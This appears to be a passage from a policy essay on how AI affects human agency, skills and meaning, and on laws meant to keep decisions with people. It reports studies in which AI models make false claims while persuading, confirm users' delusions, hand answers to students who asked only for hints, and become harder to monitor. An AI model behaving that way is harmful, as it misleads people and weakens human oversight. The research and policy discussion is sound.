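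Even if the Polish loss is real, patients might still gain overall. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers it by six when AI is off, patients as a group benefit as long as doctors use AI for more than 43% of them (6/14). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that eight points may overstate the benefit, because using AI at other times may have weakened the doctors who worked without it in those trials. The lost skill would matter most in a hospital that used AI for every patient and then had to work without it.

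Students who rely on AI may never acquire the skill it replaces. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports. Students with a version that gave hints and withheld answers solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did as well on the test as those who had worked alone. In both groups, success during practice was a poor guide to learning.

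Even a few minutes of AI help can make adults perform worse once it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the better controlled one, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The earlier experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules excluded more weak performers from the group without AI.

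Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use it, so the answer-seekers may already have been less motivated. Missed practice probably also explains part of the overall gap, because the people without AI had just worked through 11 similar problems. The experiment is good evidence that letting AI do an exercise prevents people from learning from it, but weak evidence that AI damages abilities they already have.

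### Changing people's minds

People lose agency when an AI persuades them with claims they can't check, on behalf of whoever controls it. Persuasion doesn't always reduce agency, because someone who changes her mind after learning new facts is using her judgement.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

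The most persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, though they still mislead people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI also increased charity donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did, with both measured against a chat on an unrelated subject. Its advantage in debate seems to come from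 the amount it can write. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt the persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This is a problem for any system of oversight that relies on people to judge whether an AI's explanation of its recommendation is sound.

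Most of the persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If one voter in ten had a single such conversation, an effect of 1.9 points would move average opinion by about 0.2 points. Someone who discussed politics with the same chatbot every week might be affected much more, but the experiments didn't test that. Participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and perhaps few voters would choose to argue with a chatbot for that long.

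### Leaving personal choices to AI

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often people give up their own judgement in everyday use. An AI model rated each conversation for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude decide actions that depended on the user's own values.

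Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common severe cases, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or gave invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

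Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romance, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. A few returned to say they regretted what they had sent, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. The figures for risk, by contrast, include people who sent a draft they had asked for because it expressed exactly what they meant.

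Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they had expressed regret. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. But when the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training, it neither clearly encouraged such answers nor reliably discouraged them. Risky conversations also became more common during 2025 among those that users rated, but different kinds of people may have been leaving ratings by then. The study covered only one company's chatbot and examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't track how anyone's reliance changed over time.

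### Testing whether models support agency

Developers could look for these problems before release. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated requests per behaviour. Another AI model graded every answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
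|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 40% |
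| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42% |

The score for learning is especially poor because the simulated students had asked for guidance without the answer, and models typically explained the method and then gave the answer anyway. Some low scores seem to reflect companies' choices more than technical limits. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but their successors, the Claude 4 models, scored between 12% and 24%.

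A higher score isn't always better for the user. In the test of value manipulation, for example, someone might care a great deal about palindromes and have to choose between them and money. A model loses points if it asks whether the palindrome is worth the money, though a good friend might ask the same thing. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what supports agency, and they advise companies not to treat the scores as targets.

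The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. More recently, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models showed the behaviour that experts wanted in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. These averages cover many aspects of wellbeing, including health, privacy and relationships, so they don't measure agency alone. Both benchmarks use simulated users, so they measure how models behave, not how using them affects people.

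### Why people approve bad recommendations

Automation bias is most serious when someone's job is to check the machine. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Even experts sometimes follow wrong suggestions from an AI. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions, but it suggests that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

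Reviewers can also make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

As the AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors, she must wrongly overturn fewer than about one in 250 correct decisions to lower the overall error rate. If she wrongly overturns one in 200, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%.

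### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws increasingly require a person to oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking required of them. He argues that such policies can do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. He also argues that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who had little chance of preventing it, while the people who bought and designed the system escape responsibility.

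Green would make agencies justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm was suitable for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review worked. The public would then have a chance to examine and reject the proposal. For example, a ministry that wanted software to flag parents for child protection investigations would first have to test whether officers who read the files caught the software's mistakes. Promising that an officer would read every file wouldn't be enough to answer concerns about accuracy.

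Defenders of human review can reply that a caseworker who catches a few errors is better than no caseworker, and that people need someone to whom they can appeal. Robodebt supports this reply, since it sent out false demands with no staff to stop them. But Green's argument allows for human review that works. It is aimed at governments that treat the presence of a human as proof that a system is safe, and it is convincing against them. The problem may also grow as AI advances, since Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

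### What makes review better

Training alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from AI's errors. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from ChatGPT after all had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. Because all the doctors had the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

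The design of the review task also affects how well people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check labels suggested by an AI. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged were more likely than the others to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. An office could apply the first finding simply by letting reviewers send doubtful cases to a colleague instead of making them redo the work themselves.

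Making people think before they see the AI's answer can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs that do this reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so managers who chose software by asking staff what they liked would probably reject the most effective ones.

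People can't choose the best option if AI has already removed it from the list. A city council might freely choose among three sites for a hospital without learning that software had discarded a fourth that most residents would have preferred. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this agenda control. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled groups that make decisions together, and tracked how many humans and AIs belonged to the coalitions able to settle the outcome. In their model, people can lose influence when AI replaces them, when AI systems join the group, or when AI selects the options, even if people keep every vote.

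Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. His team is developing "agency audits" based on such measures. However, override rates would not reveal agenda control, because the councillors had no recommendation to reject. To detect it, an auditor would have to ask people to list their own options and then compare their list with the AI's.

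### When AI makes people more capable

AI can also teach the people who use it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and the least experienced workers gained most. During outages, workers who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, perhaps because they still had to talk to the customer and could see which replies worked. The most experienced workers gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

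Persuasion can also leave people better informed. Sturgeon and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. AI can quickly produce many relevant facts, which makes it dangerous when used for campaigning but also good at answering a conspiracy theorist's particular objections.

People can gain agency from AI even if they learn nothing. Boudreaux says he can now build apps and simulations that he never expected to make. If he lost access to AI he would lose this ability, but he would be no worse off than before. *Who's in Charge?* argues that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. This is right as long as the replacement is reliable and its owner can't use it to control people. A driver can switch to another navigation app in a minute, but an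 official who can no longer assess a claim has no such alternative if her office has only one system and nobody else remembers how to do the work.

### How a lasting loss would show itself

Liu and colleagues measured their participants' performance minutes after removing the AI, and Budzyń and colleagues had only three months of data after the software arrived. A lasting loss of agency would build up over years, remain after the AI was gone, and be hard to repair with training. With years of use, the effects in these studies might become much larger, or they might disappear as people learned when to trust AI and when to work alone.

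A government could test whether relying on AI weakens judgement by staggering the introduction of a new system. It might give the system to a randomly chosen half of its benefits offices now and to the rest three years later. Each year, staff in both groups would decide a set of test cases without AI. At the end, the government would retrain anyone whose performance had declined and measure how long recovery took. If people recovered within a few weeks, the loss would be manageable. If it took years, the government would have good reason to have people keep doing some of the work permanently.

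Even this trial would miss people who had never worked without AI. The "inexperienced" doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before joining the study, so they had experience of working without it. A doctor who used the software from her first day of training would have no earlier performance to compare with her current skill. A hospital could learn which skills she had failed to develop only by training some of her classmates without the software.

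## Whether life keeps its meaning when human work is not needed

A doctor could keep her skill and judgement but have no patients who need them. Many people expect that to be a loss even for someone who never has to worry about money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, cites an American poll in which 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

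### What people get from a job

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get five things they weren't looking for: a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity, and a shared purpose. David Fryer replied that unemployment hurts mainly because a lack of money keeps people from planning their lives. Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories among unemployed Australians. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain best predicted how people in that study felt, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered.

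AI would not threaten all of these equally.

| What work provides | How AI could threaten it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Employers stop paying for human labour | Benefits, or a share of AI's profits |
| Status | A job title no longer earns respect | Respect for sport, art or service to a neighbourhood |
| Daily structure | Nobody expects you at nine o'clock | Classes, clubs, religious practice |
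| Being needed by others | Customers and colleagues can manage without you | Friends and relatives who want you in particular |
| Achievement | AI gets there first | Contests that exclude AI |

Being needed is probably the hardest to replace, because it depends on whether other people actually need you. A government can send everyone a cheque and pay for a choir in every town, but it can't make patients need a human doctor if a machine treats them better.

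Earlier automation threatened meaningful work less. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be those people found least satisfying and meaningful. By 2023 this pattern had disappeared, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), because generative AI can do some of the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives.

### Games and other chosen difficulties

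Danaher would welcome the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that jobs give employers too much power over people and take up too much of their lives. But he also worries that if machines do everything that improves the world, people's efforts will no longer make a difference to it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) recounts this as the "severance problem".

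Danaher's answer relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants the difficulty. Nobody needed the ball in the hole, so she loses nothing if a machine can put it there. Danaher thinks people could build good lives around such games, developing skills and friendships as they play.

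Chess supports the idea that games could give people meaning when their work is not needed. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still play, watch and admire one another's games. *Ten Hard Problems* makes the same point about sport and suggests that competition between humans may be enough for meaning. But most chess players also have jobs or families that depend on them, so their enjoyment of the game is weak evidence that games alone could make a life meaningful.

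In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which technology removes the practical reasons for leisure as well as for work. For example, people run partly to stay fit, but a pill might do that, and a machine might do the necessary work of looking after children better than their parents. Bostrom replies that pleasure and rich experience need no further purpose, and that people can set themselves artificial goals. Some purposes would also remain because they involve a particular person, as when a grandmother wants a visit from her grandson and wouldn't accept a robot in his place.

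Danaher and Bostrom make a good case that life could be enjoyable and absorbing. Their case is weaker if meaning requires a purpose that people don't invent for themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to rescue an injured walker has a purpose that already mattered, unlike someone who chooses the difficulty of climbing when she could take the cable car. In a world with perfect machines, many people would climb for the challenge, but hardly anyone would climb to rescue someone.

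### Friendship or labour

In a passage from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *thoughts on machines of loving grace* (2025), Amodei writes that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, not from economic labour. He adds that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He considers the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning.

Amodei's remark about being the best deals with being outperformed, which is different from being unnecessary. An average plumber knows that better plumbers exist, but people still need her to fix their burst pipes. Amodei does acknowledge that people can still contribute today, and that some find meaning in doing so.

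Collier writes in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* that there is an emerging consensus that people will still have relationships once machines can do everything else. The economist Alex Imas expects some paid work to survive in a "relational sector", where customers want a human being. That would keep some people needed, though it would suit sociable people better than shy ones. A job also lets people be useful to strangers who feel no particular affection for them. If friendship became the main source of meaning, people with few friends would lose this other way to find it.

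Pope Leo XIV puts more weight on work itself. Soon after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. He added that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

John Paul II set out the Catholic teaching behind that concern in *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He argued that work has dignity because a person does it, whatever it produces, and that people become more fully human by working. On this view, a carpenter loses something when a factory replaces her, even if she gets a generous pension and the factory makes better chairs. But she could keep making chairs after the factory opened, and that work would still have dignity. John Paul counted study and caring for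 a family as work, so his position is closer to Danaher's than it first appears. The main difference is that Catholic teaching expects work to serve other people, while a game doesn't have to.

### Work compared with the same amount of cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated the value of work from the value of its pay. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not legally take jobs there. One group received 450 taka (about $5) a week for answering a short survey. Another earned the same amount on average by working three days a week, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. A control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

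After eight weeks, people with the job were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. The job raised an overall index of psychological and social wellbeing by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. When the job ended, about 70% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. About 55% chose the unpaid work even when offered 200 taka to answer a brief survey instead.

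Hussam and colleagues also looked for why the job helped. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference, and the job hardly changed how much people socialised. The clearest effect was on how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family if they had the job and lower if they only got the cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. This pattern fits the idea that being needed matters more than being busy, though the experiment wasn't designed to settle which part of the job helped.

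This study is an uncertain guide to a world where nobody's work is needed. The refugees had fled mass violence, 78% showed signs of depression at the start, and many spent hours each day idle. The researchers had also told them, plausibly, that the records would help aid organisations serve the camp. If everyone knew that a sensor could collect the same information, the job might do much less for people's self-respect. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit would last.

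Cash also did little lasting good for mental health in the United States, a much richer country. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress at first, but the effect had faded by the second year. But most recipients kept working and everyone knew the money would stop, so the trial tested something very different from a permanent income in a society without jobs.

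### Retired, sacked or suddenly rich

The experience of retirees suggests that losing work doesn't take the meaning out of life. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70% felt much the same as before, 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5% felt better. That study included only people who lived for roughly eight years after retiring, which may have made the results more positive.

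People who lose their jobs do far worse than people who retire. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of death that year, and their risk was still 11% higher 20 years later. Choice seems to explain much of the difference between job loss and retirement. Between 20 and 30% of retirees feel that illness, family duties or an employer forced them to retire. They are less healthy and less happy than those who left willingly, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income.

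Expectations matter as well. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody now expects them to have a job. This is one of the best reasons for optimism about a society without work, since the shame of unemployment might disappear if everyone were unemployed. But the shame would probably get worse first, while some people had lost their jobs to AI and their neighbours had not.

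Retirees are also a special case because most of them have already had a career. A retired nurse can remember the patients she helped, and younger people still run the hospital. Someone who had never been needed would have no such memories. Early retirement also causes a measurable decline in memory and other mental abilities.

Studies of lottery winners suggest that many people want to keep working when they don't need the money. In American and Swedish studies, where average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million, 85 to 89% of winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. But the winners' employers still needed them, so these studies can't show whether they would have done a job that existed only to keep them occupied.

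Volunteering comes closer to testing that. Older people seem to benefit from volunteering for as little as an hour a week, and they benefit more when they feel appreciated. This suggests that a society might need only a small amount of real work for each person, though somebody would have to appreciate it.

### Mathematicians whose problems AI can solve

Young mathematicians are already learning what it is like when a machine can do the work they trained for. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that 69.9% thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a few months earlier. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms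 Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only 9% thought they were more likely to stay and that 77% felt less motivated to do research. The respondents answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Some of this is about jobs. About 76% of respondents expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), one wondered why a university would pay a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year when it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI computing. Poor prospects can drive young scientists away even when AI is not the cause. In *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers after the American government disrupted science funding in early 2025. The share who expected to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months.

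But the mathematicians' answers also point to a loss that secure jobs wouldn't fix. More than half said they would leave if their work consisted only of digesting AI's proofs, which means turning them into something people can follow. They said this even though solving problems was only their third most common reason for choosing the subject, behind understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. For at least one respondent, understanding came from the struggle. This mathematician compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it safely, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there.

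Danaher might suggest that mathematicians treat mathematics as a game and agree to leave AI out of it. DeepTech recounts that one research group tried this, sharing a problem with a visitor on the understanding that they would work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. Chess survives as a human contest partly because tournaments ban computers and punish cheats, but mathematics has no one to enforce such a ban and rewards whoever publishes first.

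Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want to change those rewards so that universities judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and teaching, and less by who proved what first. Some of the survey's respondents doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people to explain proofs found by machines, or that people would still be needed even for this work once AI could do it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks human expertise in mathematics might disappear altogether.

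The survey probably makes the mood look worse than it is. People chose whether to take part, so it may have attracted the unhappiest. A reporter who spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer found many of them optimistic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Mathematicians also identify with their work more than most people do, whereas a warehouse worker who lost a dull job but kept her pay might feel relieved.

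### Whether the state should do anything about it

There are good reasons to treat meaning as a private matter. People find it in God, children, music or football, and a government that tried to provide it would have to favour some of these over others. People need free time and money for the games Danaher describes and the friendships Amodei describes, but they don't need the government to give them a purpose. Protecting jobs for the sake of the people who hold them could also backfire. Parents would probably not accept worse schooling to keep teachers fulfilled, and a teacher might stop finding her job fulfilling if she knew she kept it only because the law barred a better machine from doing it.

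The case for treating meaning as a political matter is that individuals don't control many of the conditions they need for it. Whether someone leaves work willingly may depend on how fast her industry automates and what the law lets her employer do. A young mathematician can't change what universities reward. Chan and colleagues conclude that money alone would not be enough. They recommend letting people choose whether to leave work, and supporting alternatives such as volunteering. A government could do both without telling people what should give their lives meaning.

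A government could also create jobs, as the Gulf states did with their oil money. Citizens had secure, well-paid and fairly light work in the public sector, and public employees were happier than private ones. But many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a government post came up, and the arrangement depended on the state's revenue. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of dependence with that of a spouse who has no income of her own. She may be content, but she will find it harder to leave if the marriage goes wrong.

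People might find plenty of purpose in chess, prayer and grandchildren, but these would not give them the bargaining power of workers who can strike. A government could therefore leave citizens to find their own meaning and still owe them another way to say no. It could also keep relying on them for public decisions by giving them real work as jurors, councillors and school board members.

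## Laws and limits meant to keep decisions with people

Legislators can also require people to stay involved in decisions that AI could make alone. The European Union's main rule of this kind requires human oversight of each high-risk AI system. Newer proposals would let governments block a model or limit how capable AI becomes. Each measure gives someone the power to stop an AI. Giving that power to a minister whom voters can remove protects democratic authority, whereas giving it to a chief executive who answers only to shareholders keeps the AI under human control but not public control.

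### A human overseer for each high-risk system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that schools use to mark exams, employers use to screen applicants, and public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
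- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

If a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities. Another article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

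These rules are meant to ensure that someone catches a system's wrong or unfair decisions. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system have until August 2030. So if an AI helps to cut a European's benefits in December 2026, that person can't yet rely on Article 14.

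The hypothetical benefits office with nine officials shows how the duty could fail even once it applies. The supplier could comply by providing clear instructions and a working override. The office would find it harder to comply, because an official who has never assessed a claim hardly has the necessary competence. It could fix this by training the nine, but they could still decide only a fifth of the claims by hand. Article 14 protects people's ability to overrule a system but doesn't protect their ability to do the work without it. In the experiments on automation bias, even trained reviewers often accepted a machine's mistakes.

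The Act has other gaps. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, which applied a fixed formula. A developer can avoid the high-risk rules if its system only does preparatory work for a human assessment and doesn't profile anyone. Companies that break the oversight rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides to what extent to fine its own public bodies. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an automated army.

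### Principles that bind nobody yet

The European Commission's group of chief scientific advisers and its separate ethics advisory group issued a joint statement in November 2026. Neither group can make law, so the statement can change what companies or officials must do only if the Commission turns it into a proposal that the European Parliament and the member governments accept. The ethics group had argued in 2018 that people, rather than computers, should ultimately remain in control and carry the moral responsibility. The EU wrote a version of that principle into Article 14 but then delayed the article, so agreement on a principle does not guarantee that anyone will soon have to follow it.

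Britain hopes for much wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Burnham responded to the danger of recursive self-improvement by proposing a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles, which it calls guardrails. Some would be much easier to check than others.

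| Principle | What an inspector could check | What the principle leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Whether operators can stop a system during a drill | Whose wishes count when people disagree |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Whether reports arrive, and how soon | What counts as an incident, and how much the public sees |
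| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Whether the experts got the access they asked for | Who chooses them, and whether they can stop anything |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Some safeguards against misuse | What counts as good, and who decides |

The principles on disclosure and independent checks would do the most for democracy, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for a risk they have never heard of. These principles are also modest enough that even governments opposed to a slowdown, such as the Trump administration, might accept them.

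The Compact is still a proposal. Burnham has promised that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and he has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027 (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). That is a long wait if Burnham is right that the world is approaching a tipping point. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This could leave Britain without binding rules of its own while it waits for other countries.

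Even if the G20 adopted the Compact, a government could sign it and then do nothing, because G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their rulers out. In those countries, a promise to keep AI under human control would amount to a promise to keep it under the current rulers' control.

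### Three American bills

The United States could act faster, because most of the leading AI companies are there. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded that the leading companies "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory national standards. OpenAI wants those standards to apply only to the few companies building the most capable systems. Lehane didn't endorse a particular federal bill.

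Three proposals were before members of Congress in early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the federal government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, such as those that already require companies to plan for catastrophic risks. They differ mainly in when the government could act and what it could demand.

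| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Who may block a model | The federal government | The federal government | The federal government |
| Grounds | The model is dangerous, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | The model is dangerous, or its developer has not obtained approval for release | The model is dangerous; the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
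| Other powers and duties | Evaluations | Evaluations | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Requiring approval before release changes what happens when the regulator runs out of time. Suppose companies finish 14 advanced models in a year and the regulator has the staff to examine only 10. If developers need approval, the other four must wait. If the government can only block releases, the four can go on sale unless an official steps in. Requiring approval is therefore safer when officials are overworked, but it also lets a slow or hostile agency hold up a harmless product.

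The grounds for blocking a model matter just as much. If the law sets a written standard, a company can ask a court to check whether officials applied it correctly. Without one, the administration could call any model it disliked "dangerous", including a chatbot that criticised the president. The FRONTIER Act is weaker than its rivals on this point, although its fewer fixed rules would also make it easier to adapt as the technology changed.

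A rule that applies only at release would not cover a company that used a dangerous model internally. The SAFE AI Act handles this better because evaluators working inside a company could see a model before it went on sale. The Act's liability rule would also cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, making the developer pay for the damage even though nobody had intended the attack.

None of the three is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would not start until September 2028.

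### Agreeing on a limit to capability

Support for controlling AI's overall pace grew inside AI companies during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone.

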